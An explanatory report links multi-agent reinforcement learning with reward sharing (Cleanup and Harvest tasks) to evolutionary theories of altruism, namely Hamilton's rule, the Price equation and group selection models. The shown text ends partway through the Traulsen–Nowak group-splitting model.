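# Whether group-level reward in multi-agent training produces stable altruism

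## Altruism, social dilemmas and training by reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The designer decides whether the reward measures the agent's own success, the success of its whole group, or a mixture. This choice matters most in tasks where an agent can help the others only by reducing its own success, because an agent rewarded only for its own success can get more reward by not helping.

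Evolutionary biologists face a similar problem. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, yet sterile worker ants leave none and spend their lives raising the queen's. Some biologists explain this altruism by relatedness, because helpers tend to help those who carry the same genes. An inequality known as Hamilton's rule states how closely related they must be for selection to favour helping. Others explain it by competition between groups, since a group with many helpers may outlast a group with few. Biologists disagree about how much the two explanations differ.

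To get AI agents to cooperate, a designer can reward every member of a team for the team's result, copy the members of successful teams and discard the rest, or run every member on the same neural network. Each intervention can produce cooperation for a different reason, and that cooperation may break down in different circumstances, though people often speak of the three as if they were one.

### What counts as altruism

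Biologists define altruism by its effects, not by the good intentions the word implies in everyday speech. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines it as behaviour that reduces the actor's lifetime number of offspring and increases the recipient's. An ant can therefore be an altruist, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out, ants presumably have no conscious intentions. Because the definition doesn't depend on intentions, it also suits artificial agents, provided offspring are replaced with another measure. This report uses *base payoff*, which is what an agent itself gains or loses in the task before anyone shares or reshapes the rewards. An act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's base payoff and raises that of others.

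West and colleagues propose the term *mutual benefit* for behaviour that raises the payoffs of both the actor and the recipient. For example, an animal that joins a herd lowers the risk of being eaten for itself and for the others. Such behaviour needs no special explanation, since an animal that stayed outside would be worse off, and an AI agent that learns purely from its own payoff can find it unaided. So when agents in an experiment help one another, the result is evidence about altruism only if the helpers could have earned more by not helping.

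Altruism can be hard to distinguish from mutual benefit when the helper is repaid later. A vampire bat that regurgitates blood for a hungry neighbour loses a meal tonight and may get one next week. If the bat gains more than it loses over its lifetime, the sharing is mutual benefit. For an AI agent, the natural equivalent of a lifetime is an *episode*, one complete run of the task, and the relevant sum is the agent's total base payoff over it.

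An agent rewarded for its team's success raises its own reward by helping, so its help can look like self-interest. Biologists have met the same objection to kin selection, which explains altruism by relatedness. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this objection reserves the word "altruistic" for behaviour that cannot evolve. Similarly, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward it optimizes, so it could never sustain altruism if altruism had to lower that reward. The useful question is which rewards sustain behaviour that lowers the agent's base payoff.

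### Two small games

The simplest model has two players, each of whom chooses whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper *c* and gives the partner *b*, where *b* is larger than *c* and both are above zero. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a player's payoffs are these:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | *b* − *c* = 2 | −*c* = −1 |
| **Player does not help** | *b* = 3 | 0 |

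Whatever the partner does, the player earns 1 more by not helping. If both players reason this way, each earns 0 instead of the 2 they would earn if both helped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call helping "cooperating" and refusing to help "defecting". A *defector* benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating in return. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents a standard prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, which is the same game with 1 added to every payoff.

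In some dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two altruists get 11 each, two selfish players get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish player gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. Defecting therefore gains 9 against an altruist but only 5 against a selfish partner. In the game with *b* and *c*, the gain is always *c*, which keeps the arithmetic easy but leaves out such cases.

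The *public goods game* extends the problem to *n* players. Each player has some tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *k* and divides it equally among all players, whether they contributed or not. With five players, ten tokens each and *k* = 3, the pot grows from 50 to 150 if everyone contributes everything, and each player ends with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But a player who contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything gets 24 from the pot, keeps the original 10, and ends with 34.

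A player who contributes a token gets back *k*/*n* of it, here 0.6, and so loses 0.4. The other four players gain 0.6 each. The dilemma exists as long as *k* lies between 1 and *n*. If *k* were above *n*, contributors would get back more than they put in, and contributing would count as mutual benefit. With ten players and the same *k*, the contributor gets back only 0.3 of each token.

### How agents learn from reward

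An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input and outputs an action. At the start of training, the choices are close to random. The *training reward* is the number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy so that actions that led to more training reward become more likely. Over millions of steps, these small adjustments add up to skilled behaviour.

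Leibo and colleagues used Q-learning, a common method in which the network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After every action, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the best estimate for the situation that followed, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards this better-informed figure. The agents usually take the action with the highest estimate, but in a shrinking share of cases they act at random to discover alternatives. Later rewards count for less, which weakens the incentive to help when the benefit is slow to arrive. At the discount of 0.99 per step in these experiments, an apple a hundred steps away is weighted about 37% as much as an apple now.

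When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing because it includes the others. Leibo and colleagues' agents do not reason about how their own behaviour will change what the others learn, so they cannot decide to hold back in order to teach their neighbours restraint. By trial and error, they discover only how much reward holding back brings given their neighbours' current behaviour.

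The designer's main choice is what to feed in as training reward. Under *individual reward*, each agent's training reward is its own base payoff. Under *team reward*, every member receives the same number, usually the sum or the average of all base payoffs. Between them lies a range of mixtures, which a *sharing weight*, *w*, describes:

training reward = own base payoff + *w* × (sum of the others' base payoffs)

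At *w* = 0 this is individual reward, and at *w* = 1 it is team reward. Suppose an agent in the two-player game has *w* = 0.5 and helps a partner who does not help back. Its base payoff is −1 and its training reward is −1 + 0.5 × 3, or 0.5. The act is altruistic, and training strengthens it.

Researchers write the mixture of an agent's own reward and the others' rewards in several ways. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test environments, uses a scheme called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a proportion *s* of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. The equivalent sharing weight, which is the weight on each other agent's reward relative to the agent's own, is *w* = (1 − *s*) / ((*n* − 1)*s*) in a group of *n* agents. In a group of seven, a sharing weight of one half means that an agent keeps a quarter of its earnings and gives an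 eighth to each of the other six. A low *s* can therefore look more generous than it is, since this agent still keeps twice as much as it gives to any other agent.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the relevant experiments use two tasks that resemble simple video games. Agents move around a grid, see only the part of it near them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave both tasks what became their usual form, with five agents learning at once, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018).

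*Cleanup* is a public goods game played out in space and time. Apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water, where waste builds up. On each step, more waste has a 50% chance of appearing, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at that limit. Each episode starts at the limit, so no agent can eat until at least one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward in itself and takes the cleaner away from the field, where the others can eat the apples that the cleaning makes possible.

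Altruism in *Harvest* requires restraint rather than the work it takes in Cleanup. Apples grow back by themselves, at a rate that depends on how many others remain close by. In the version used by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot with three or more apples within two squares has a 5% chance per step of growing a new one, or an average wait of 20 steps. The chance falls to 2% with two apples nearby and 0.5% with one, which means an average wait of 200 steps in an episode of 1,000. With none nearby, it is zero for the rest of the episode. An agent that takes the last apples in a patch therefore gains a little immediately but destroys the patch for everyone.

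Cleaning and restraint are not always altruistic. Harvest is based on an earlier game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which first put a single agent alone on a small map. The agent learned to harvest sustainably, because no one else could take the apples it left. In Cleanup, whether cleaning is altruistic depends on how many others clean. Guo and colleagues used plots called Schelling diagrams to compare the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in groups of different make-up. In their version, apples grew only with at least three cooperators, and the incentive to defect appeared once enough others were cleaning. An agent may therefore be acting in its own interest when no apples would grow without its cleaning.

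Punishment also makes altruism harder to identify. Agents in the Hughes version have a beam that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. When other agents reliably use it against greedy harvesters, restraint earns more reward than greed, so any altruism would be in the agents that give up reward to punish.

The rules also vary between versions, so apple counts from one version cannot be compared with counts from another. In Guo and colleagues' version of Harvest, the chances of regrowth are 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.1%, between a fifth and a half of the earlier figures. In their version of Cleanup, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps.

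### Three meanings of "stable"

Cooperation can be stable in at least three senses. It may persist while the same agents keep training on the same reward. It may resist invasion, meaning that a few selfish variants cannot spread through a population of cooperators. Or it may survive a change of partners, payoffs or task. Most experiments test only one kind of stability, so their results are evidence only for that kind.

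A short experiment can be misleading about whether altruism persists under continued training. Perolat and colleagues trained agents on individual reward. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful and the group's total was close to its highest level, but only because the agents were still bad at finding apples, not because they were restraining themselves. As they got better, they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random. The total recovered from about episode 1,500, eventually to slightly above its starting level, because the agents had learned to hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples could grow back. A high group total is therefore weak evidence of altruism unless someone also looks at how the agents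 achieved it.

Invasion requires a population and a way of copying agents. In a large population of helpers who meet in random pairs and play the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each earns 2. A single defector earns 3, and if agents that earn more leave more copies, defectors multiply until everyone earns nothing. Biologists call this "subversion from within", and in the 1960s it persuaded most of them that group selection was too weak to explain altruism. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no copying step, but some systems add one. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) kept a population of 50 agents, drew five at a time to play, and combined fast learning within each agent with slow evolution across the population.

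Cooperation that is stable under training can still be invaded by agents that never help. Under team reward, an act of help in the two-player game adds *b* − *c* = 2 to the reward on which both players train, so further training does not favor removing it. But a variant that never helps earns a higher base payoff than one that helps, and it will spread wherever base payoff determines which agents are copied.

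The remaining kind of stability concerns how an agent behaves outside its training conditions. Melting Pot, an older collection of multi-agent tasks from which Guo and colleagues derived most of theirs, measures how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. An agent whose teammates always cleaned the river may never have learned to clean, and one that always cleaned may keep cleaning among unfamiliar partners who only eat. Changing the payoffs is a different test, since a policy that learned to help when helping meant giving up little reward may not have learned to stop, or to continue, when it means giving up more. A new task is the most demanding test, because an agent that learned in Cleanup to walk to the water and fire a cleaning beam has learned nothing about leaving the last apple on a tree.

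## Inclusive fitness and group selection: two accounts of how altruism spreads

Inclusive fitness explains altruism by relatedness, and group selection explains it by competition between groups. Each has its own short equation, and in simple cases the two give the same answer. Most biologists who study social behaviour regard them as the same theory written in two ways. A minority disagree, and their objection matters most when the value of helping depends on how many others help, as it does in Cleanup.

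### Hamilton's rule

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Hamilton (1964) worked out the mathematics behind the joke in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*. He defined *fitness* as the number of adult offspring an individual produces, and relatedness, *r*, as the fraction of a relative's genes that are copies of one's own through shared ancestry. The value of *r* is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for clones.

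Suppose an individual gives up *c* offspring so that a relative can have *b* more. A fraction *r* of that benefit goes to copies of the helper's own genes. The rest goes to other genes, in the proportions in which the population already has them, so it enlarges the population without changing its make-up. The helper's genes gain *rb* and lose *c*, and a gene for helping spreads if

*rb* > *c*

This inequality is Hamilton's rule. In Hamilton's version, the benefit divided by the cost must exceed 1/*r*, so the benefit of helping a sibling must be more than twice the cost, and the benefit of helping a cousin more than eight times. The rule also limits selfishness. In Hamilton's model, siblings take from each other only if the taker can use at least half of what the other loses. Between clones, a gene for giving help whose benefit equals its cost would be neutral, because it makes no difference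 which clone reproduces.

Hamilton also defined *inclusive fitness*, the quantity that individuals behaving this way would seem to maximize. It counts an individual's own offspring, excluding the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, and adds the individual's effects on its neighbours' offspring, each multiplied by *r*. This resembles a training reward with a sharing weight *w*, except that a designer chooses *w*, while *r* depends on who interacts with whom. According to Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, the concept's main attraction is that a biologist can imagine being the animal and ask how it should act to raise its inclusive fitness, because the quantity includes only effects that the animal causes.

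The derivation needs several assumptions, most of which Hamilton pointed out. Selection must be slow, or the ordinary coefficients of relationship are only approximate. A new mutation does not fit the model, because the carrier's siblings may not have it. The derivation also assumes that an act has the same effect whatever the recipient's genes, and this assumption later became the centre of the dispute.

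The rule works even if animals don't recognize their relatives. Hamilton pointed out that in "viscous" populations, where individuals stay near their birthplace, neighbours tend to be kin, so an animal that helps whoever is nearby will often help relatives. He expected helping to be most common in such species. The rule doesn't require shared ancestry either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamilton argued in the 1970s that a more general correlation should replace the coefficient of relationship. If a gene for altruism also made its carriers prefer a certain feeding ground, altruists would meet there and benefit one another even if they were unrelated. In this wider sense, *r* measures how much more likely than chance an altruist's beneficiaries are to be altruists themselves. Kinship is still the most common reason for *r* to be above zero in nature.

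### The Price equation

The mathematics of group selection starts from a more general result by George Price. Price (1970) related the change in a gene's frequency to the *covariance* between how many copies of the gene individuals carry and how many offspring they have. A covariance is calculated by multiplying each individual's difference from the average on one measure by its difference from the average on the other, then averaging the products. It is positive if individuals that are high on one measure tend to be high on the other.

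Let *p* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish individual, so that the average of *p* is the share of altruists. If offspring are always of the same type as their parents, the equation is

average fitness × change in the share of altruists = cov(fitness, *p*)

Altruists become more common if they have more offspring on average than non-altruists. When offspring can differ from their parents, the full equation for this change has a second term for those differences.

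Price noted that the equation holds for sexual and asexual species, for any interaction among genes, and even for imaginary species with more than two sexes. It also applies outside genetics. For example, if students with a higher IQ are more likely to pass a course that does not change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who start it and those who pass.

Group selection, Price wrote, would need more complex mathematics, which he planned to publish later. Birch and Okasha give the result and credit it to a paper of 1972. When groups are of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

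cov(fitness, *p*) = cov(group's average fitness, group's share of altruists) + average of cov(fitness, *p*) within each group

*Between-group selection* favors altruism if groups with more altruists produce more offspring per member. *Within-group selection* works against it because selfish members do better than the altruists in their group. Altruism spreads if between-group selection is the stronger of the two.

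### One example, worked both ways

Suppose one group of ten has eight altruists and another has two. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10. Each altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 5 units, which are split evenly among all ten members of its group, itself included, so each member gets 0.5. The altruist therefore ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had not helped.

| | First group | Second group |
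|---|---|---|
| **Altruists before** | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| **Offspring per altruist** | 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 | 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 |
| **Offspring per selfish member** | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| **All offspring** | 132 | 108 |
| **Altruists after** | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) |

The share of altruists falls within each group. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% (10 of 20) to 51.7% (124 of 240), because the group with most of the altruists produces more offspring.

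The Price equation separates the two effects. The groups' average fitnesses are 13.2 and 10.8, each 1.2 from the overall average of 12, and their shares of altruists are each 0.3 from the overall share of 0.5. The between-group covariance is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Within each group, the covariance is −0.16, because selfish members have one more offspring than altruists. Dividing both covariances by the average fitness of 12 gives +0.030 from between-group selection and −0.013 from within-group selection, so the overall share of altruists rises by 0.017.

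Hamilton's rule gives the same result without comparing the groups' output. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruist, since eight of the ten altruists are in the 80% group and two are in the 20% group. The average selfish individual lives in a group that is 32% altruist. The difference, 0.36, is *r*. The rule gives 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8, which is positive, so altruism should spread. This 0.8 is also the difference in average number of offspring between altruists (12.4) and selfish individuals (11.6).

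This calculation counts the altruist among its own beneficiaries. Birch and Okasha's derivation counts only an individual's partners, which changes the inputs but gives the same result. Relatedness to the other nine members is about 0.29, the benefit they receive is 4.5, and the cost is 0.5 after subtracting what the altruist gets back, so 0.29 × 4.5 − 0.5 is again 0.8. Interpreting a relatedness figure therefore requires knowing whether it includes the actor.

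If many such groups make up a large population and their offspring scatter to form new groups of ten at random, an altruist's nine companions are no more likely than anyone else's to be altruists. Its group still has slightly more altruists than average, but only because the altruist itself makes up a tenth of the group, so *r* falls to 0.1. Hamilton's rule gives 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, and the share of altruists falls from 51.7% to about 50.6% in the next generation. In the Price equation, the between-group term shrinks from +0.030 to about +0.008, while the within-group term grows from −0.013 to about −0.019.

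The costs and benefits are the same as before, and groups with more altruists still produce more offspring. The only change is that random mixing has made the groups nearly alike, so selection between them is weak. Altruism would also disappear if the groups stayed permanently apart, because the share of altruists would fall in both groups each generation. Altruism lasts only if something keeps bringing altruists together. Biologists have used models and laboratory experiments to find out when, under those conditions, competition between groups can limit the spread of selfish members.

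### Are the two accounts equivalent?

In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists mostly treated kin selection and group selection as rival hypotheses about nature. Many now consider them equivalent ways of dividing up Price's covariance. The group method divides it into selection between groups and selection within them. The kin method uses the linear formula that best predicts an individual's fitness from its own type and the types of its partners. The effect of its own type is −*c*, the effect of its partners' types is *b*, and *r* is how strongly its partners' types are associated with its own. Both methods divide the same total, so they always give the same answer about whether altruism spreads. As Birch and Okasha put it, both express the insight that altruists must interact preferentially with one another.

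The group method applies to fewer cases, because it requires each individual to belong to exactly one group. If animals interact with whoever lives nearby, there may be no separate groups to compare, but a biologist can still calculate *r*. Birch and Okasha quote a 2008 passage in which West and colleagues argued that kin selection is also easier to use and test, and that group selection often leads to "confusion that leads to wasted effort". Birch and Okasha doubt that either method could be inherently superior when the two are so similar. They suspect that part of the preference for kin selection comes from the bad reputation of an older kind of group selection, whose proponents casually assumed that traits evolve for the good of the group.

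The argument intensified again in 2010, when Nowak, Tarnita and E. O. Wilson published *The Evolution of Eusociality* in *Nature*. Eusocial species are those, such as ants, whose colonies have sterile workers. Wilson had enthusiastically supported kin selection, but he told Discover in an interview that biologists had been "enchanted" by the theory because it seemed to have a mathematical basis. The three researchers asserted that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". In March 2011, *Nature* published a reply signed by 137 researchers, who said that the three had misunderstood evolutionary theory and misrepresented the evidence. Also in 2011, Gardner and colleagues called it "simply incorrect" that Hamilton's rule needs restrictive assumptions.

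The disagreement behind the mathematics was empirical. In earlier work with Bert Hölldobler, Wilson had argued that ecological conditions, rather than high relatedness within colonies, were the main cause of eusociality, and an algebraic equivalence cannot settle whether he was right. In support of inclusive fitness theory, Birch and Okasha note that researchers have confirmed its basic prediction, that altruists mostly help relatives, in microbes, insects and vertebrates.

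### When two helpers earn a bonus

A small change to the two-player game illustrates the mathematical disagreement. As before, a player who helps loses *c* and the partner gains *b*. Now suppose that when both players help, each also gains a bonus *d*, as when two hunters catch an animal that neither could catch alone.

An altruist's chance of meeting another altruist is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, where *p* is now the share of altruists in the population. With probability *r* the partner is of the same type because of assortment, and otherwise it is a random draw. A selfish individual meets an altruist with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Altruists therefore receive *b* more often than selfish individuals do, by a margin of *r*, and only altruists can receive *d*. They do better than selfish individuals if

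−*c* + *rb* + *d*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*) > 0

Without the bonus, the condition reduces to Hamilton's rule, which doesn't depend on *p*. The bonus makes the outcome depend on how common altruists already are. Let *c* = 1, *b* = 3, *d* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.2. The left side becomes −0.1 + 1.2*p*, which is negative when *p* is below about 0.083 and positive above. A few altruists in a selfish population rarely meet one another and die out. Once they exceed about 8.3% of the population, they earn the bonus often enough to keep spreading until everyone helps.

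In such a population, a single altruist among defectors fails, and so does a single defector among altruists, because at *p* = 1 the defector earns 1.1 less than they do. With the same payoffs, an experimenter who adds a few defectors to a population of cooperators could correctly conclude that altruism is stable, while one who adds a few cooperators to a population of defectors could correctly conclude that it cannot evolve.

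If helpers achieve less together than the sum of what each achieves alone, *d* is negative and the pattern reverses. The prisoner's dilemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is an example, with *c* = 5, *b* = 15 and *d* = −4. With *r* = 0.5, altruists spread when they make up less than 25% of the population and decline when they make up more, so both types persist.

### Three versions of Hamilton's rule

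Whether Hamilton's rule handles the bonus correctly depends on what *b* and *c* stand for. Birch and Okasha distinguish three versions of the rule and argue that the two sides in 2010 and 2011 were discussing different ones.

In the special version, *b* and *c* are the payoffs themselves. For the bonus game, this gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the cost of 1, so the rule predicts that altruism never spreads. Adding the bonus to the benefit gives 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, which is still less than 1. But altruism does spread in this game whenever altruists make up more than 8.3% of the population. The special version is exact only if payoffs add up in the same way whatever the recipient does. Birch and Okasha think this is the version Nowak and colleagues meant when they said the rule almost never holds.

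In the general version, *b* and *c* are the effects from the best straight-line formula, recalculated for whatever population is at hand. That formula has no separate place for the bonus, so the bonus ends up partly as a lower cost and partly as a higher benefit. In the example, the figures are these:

| Share of altruists | Calculated *c* | Calculated *b* | *r* × *b* | Altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
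| 5% | 0.70 | 3.30 | 0.66 | decline |
| 8.3% | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | hold steady |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 | spread |

The general version, which Gardner and colleagues were defending, gives the correct result in every row and would do so for any payoffs. Both of the seemingly contradictory claims are true when the terms are defined separately.

The approximate version replaces these statistical effects with the effect of a very small change in behaviour. It requires weak selection and additive gene effects, but not additive payoffs. Birch and Okasha say researchers use this version most, although neither side's famous sentence was about it.

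Nowak and colleagues had a further objection to the general version. In 2011 they wrote that its costs and benefits describe the whole system rather than the individual's behaviour, and so have "no explanatory power for theory or experiment". In the table, for example, the "cost" of helping falls from 0.70 to 0.25 although an altruist gives up 1 throughout.

Birch and Okasha accept part of this. A behaviour can satisfy the general rule when it is rare but not when it is common, even if payoffs and relatedness stay the same. In some simple models, raising relatedness also raises the calculated cost relative to the benefit, which makes cooperation less likely to evolve. Someone who relied on the rule and raised relatedness to promote cooperation could therefore reduce it. Birch and Okasha still think that a rule with limited predictive power can explain something by showing what otherwise different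 models have in common. They treat whether its *b* and *c* also describe causes as a separate question, and say that in some cases they clearly do not.

The idea that individuals maximize inclusive fitness needs stronger assumptions than Hamilton's rule does. Alan Grafen proved links between natural selection and individuals who act to maximize inclusive fitness, but only for additive payoffs. Birch and Okasha doubt that the proof can be extended using *b* and *c* from the general version of the rule, because these quantities change when the rest of the population does, and an animal's inclusive fitness is supposed to depend only on its own actions.

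### Van Veelen's objection and his general rule

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has gone furthest in arguing that the two accounts are not equivalent. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), he describes himself as "a group selection agnostic, but a math believer". He accepts that Hamilton's rule works for group selection if the difference one cooperator makes does not depend on how many others cooperate, as in the example of the two groups of ten. But if cooperation works only when enough others join in, he argues, no meaningful definition of cost and benefit will always make the rule give the right answer, and one can only "reverse engineer" values that make it true.

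He also separates kin selection from Hamilton's rule. The rule is a test of which way selection goes, and it can fail for relatives with complicated payoffs or succeed for unrelated individuals with simple ones. Kin selection is a process in which similar individuals interact because of common descent. By this definition, group selection is not kin selection if altruists end up together for another reason, such as people with similar norms seeking one another out.

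Birch and Okasha had already answered an earlier form of the argument. In their view, van Veelen and colleagues had shown that the group method is not equivalent to the *special* version of Hamilton's rule, which is unsurprising, but it is still equivalent to the general version. The algebra supports them on the general version, though it doesn't settle whether an equivalence obtained by letting *b* and *c* vary is useful.

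*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) addresses that question by deriving a family of rules, one for each way an individual's fitness might depend on its own behaviour and its partner's. The simplest rule ignores partners and depends only on whether carriers of a gene have more offspring on average. The next is Hamilton's rule. A third adds a term for interaction between partners, as the biologist David Queller had suggested in 1985. When *d* is the interaction benefit, this third rule becomes the condition for the bonus game.

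All of these rules correctly give the direction of selection, whatever the payoffs. Even the simplest correctly predicts that altruism spreads in the two groups of ten, where altruists average 12.4 offspring and selfish individuals 11.6. But nobody uses it to explain altruism, because it leaves out that altruists do better only through the help they receive. Van Veelen therefore argues that always giving the right direction is no reason to prefer Hamilton's rule over the others, and that one should choose the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. In the bonus game, that is the rule with the extra term, where *c*, *b* and *d* stay at 1, 3 and 1.5, and only the chance of meeting another altruist depends on *p*.

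He illustrates the point with two simulated populations in which fitness depends only on an individual's own genes. In one, fitness rises in a straight line with the genetic score, and in the other it follows a curve. A straight line fitted to the curved data still gives the correct total change, but its slope does not correspond to any real effect of the genes. Price had noticed in 1970 that a straight line gives the population's change exactly even if it fits the individual points badly, and he considered this an advantage of the equation.

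*eLife* published the paper with its reviews, which show that the field is far from agreement. The first reviewer called the paper possibly "a big step towards reconciliation", because one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it, but doubted that biologists could estimate so many extra quantities in real populations. The second largely agreed with the conclusions but questioned the statistical framing. Van Veelen treats a poorly fitting line as a statistical mistake, whereas supporters of the Price equation say they are describing a population, not drawing inferences from it. The reviewer thought problems arise when those supporters then make predictions or causal claims. The third reviewer rejected the paper's premise, writing that the usual rule is already exact, so adding terms cannot improve it, and that other researchers had published a similar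 expansion for microbes in 2010.

After van Veelen revised the paper, the second reviewer sided with him against the third, agreeing that he had already said in the original text that the usual rule applies everywhere, and that the new generality lay in the choice of statistical models. The third reviewer did not comment on the revision.

In his published response, van Veelen argues that all 12 studies collected in a 2014 review as explicit tests of Hamilton's rule were misguided, because when *b* and *c* are calculated in the general way, the rule holds whatever the animals do. He thinks biologists should instead find out which rule fits which behaviour. He concedes that his argument does little to undermine the more common kind of test, in which researchers check whether cooperation increases with relatedness, since that pattern holds under a wide range of payoffs.

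The first reviewer's practical worry is less serious for artificial agents. A field biologist can rarely change the number of altruists in a colony and count everyone's offspring again, but an experimenter can put any number of cooperating agents into Cleanup and record what each type earns. If the gap between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs stays the same as the number of cooperators changes, a single cost and benefit will describe the task. The gap does change in Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams for Cleanup, so predicting whether altruism will spread in that task also requires knowing how many agents are cooperating at the start.

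## When competition between groups holds selfish members back

In the example with two groups of ten, altruism declined once random mixing had made the groups nearly alike. Competition between groups can therefore restrain selfish members for long only if something keeps the groups different. The outcome depends on how many founders start a group, how large it grows, how many groups there are, how often members move between them, and how often whole groups split or die. In nature these quantities depend on the species, but an experimenter who evolves robots or software agents can choose them.

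### Mice in haystacks

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own numbers through their behaviour, and that this restraint evolved because it helps the group survive. In *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), Maynard Smith argued that selection could favour restrained groups only under three conditions, quoted in the blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012). Groups must spend some time in isolation, since selfish breeders displace restrained ones wherever the two mix. One or a few founders must start each group, or no group would ever consist entirely of restrained breeders. And a selfish group that outgrows its food supply must not immediately move in on its restrained neighbours' food.

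Maynard Smith's model met all three conditions. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who defends group selection, describes it in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8*. A species of mouse lives in haystacks. One fertilized female colonizes each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population and colonize new haystacks. One gene makes mice docile and another makes them aggressive. Haystacks of docile mice produce more mice, but Maynard Smith assumed that if even one of the founding pair's four genes is aggressive, the aggressive gene takes over the haystack completely before the mice leave.

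Every haystack therefore ends up entirely docile or entirely aggressive. If docile mice make up a share *p* of those that leave, both founders of a new haystack are docile with probability *p*². Suppose a docile haystack sends out *K* times as many mice as an aggressive one. The docile share then rises only if *p* is already above 1/(*K* − 1). With *K* = 3 the threshold is one half: a docile share of 60% grows to about 63% in one cycle, and a share of 40% shrinks to about 36%. With *K* at 2 or below, the docile share always falls. Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, likewise summarize the original result as showing that, unless many females mated inside their haystack before leaving, altruism needed a twofold advantage and had to be the common type already.

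In a sequel, ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9*, Wilson objects that the complete takeover makes selection within groups as strong as possible. If altruism has an ordinary cost and benefit instead, selfish genes may not have time to take over completely. In his illustration, a haystack that starts with one altruistic gene and three selfish ones goes from 25% altruistic to 8% in ten generations, while producing 40% more mice than an all-selfish haystack. The extra mice don't offset the decline in altruism, since 8% of 1.4 is only 0.11. Haystacks with more altruistic founders have to make up the loss, and in simulations that Wilson published in 1987 they could do so even when altruists were rare in the population.

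Taylor and Wilson translated the modified model into Hamilton's terms. Their relatedness figures are for two mice in the last generation before dispersal, in haystacks where the population stays constant after the founding and all mating happens after the mice leave:

| Generations in the haystack | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 mice per haystack** | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
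| **50 mice per haystack** | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Relatedness rises because, by chance, some of the four founding genes leave no copies, and copies of the others fill the haystack. This happens faster in small groups. By Hamilton's rule, the benefit must be twice the cost after one generation, but after 80 generations in a haystack of 20 it only needs to be about 4% larger than the cost. If the haystack's population keeps growing, chance has less effect, and relatedness stays near 0.55 no matter how long the mice stay there.

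The figures assume that selection is very weak. In Maynard Smith's model, groups also stayed in the haystack for many generations, and the selfish gene eliminated the altruists during that time. Long isolation therefore helps altruism if chance makes groups uniform before selection does, and hurts it if selection is faster. Taylor and Wilson also restricted their result to help given just before dispersal. In a haystack that always fills up to the same size, earlier help cannot increase the number of mice that leave.

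### Group size, number of groups and migration

In a 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, groups grow and split instead of dispersing on a schedule. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, give its rules. One individual at a time reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff. An altruist pays *c*, and the other members of its group share *b*. When a group exceeds its maximum size *n*, a random member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and a random group somewhere in the population disappears. Selfish members multiply faster within a group, but groups of altruists grow faster and so split more often. With *m* groups, selection favours altruism if

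*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

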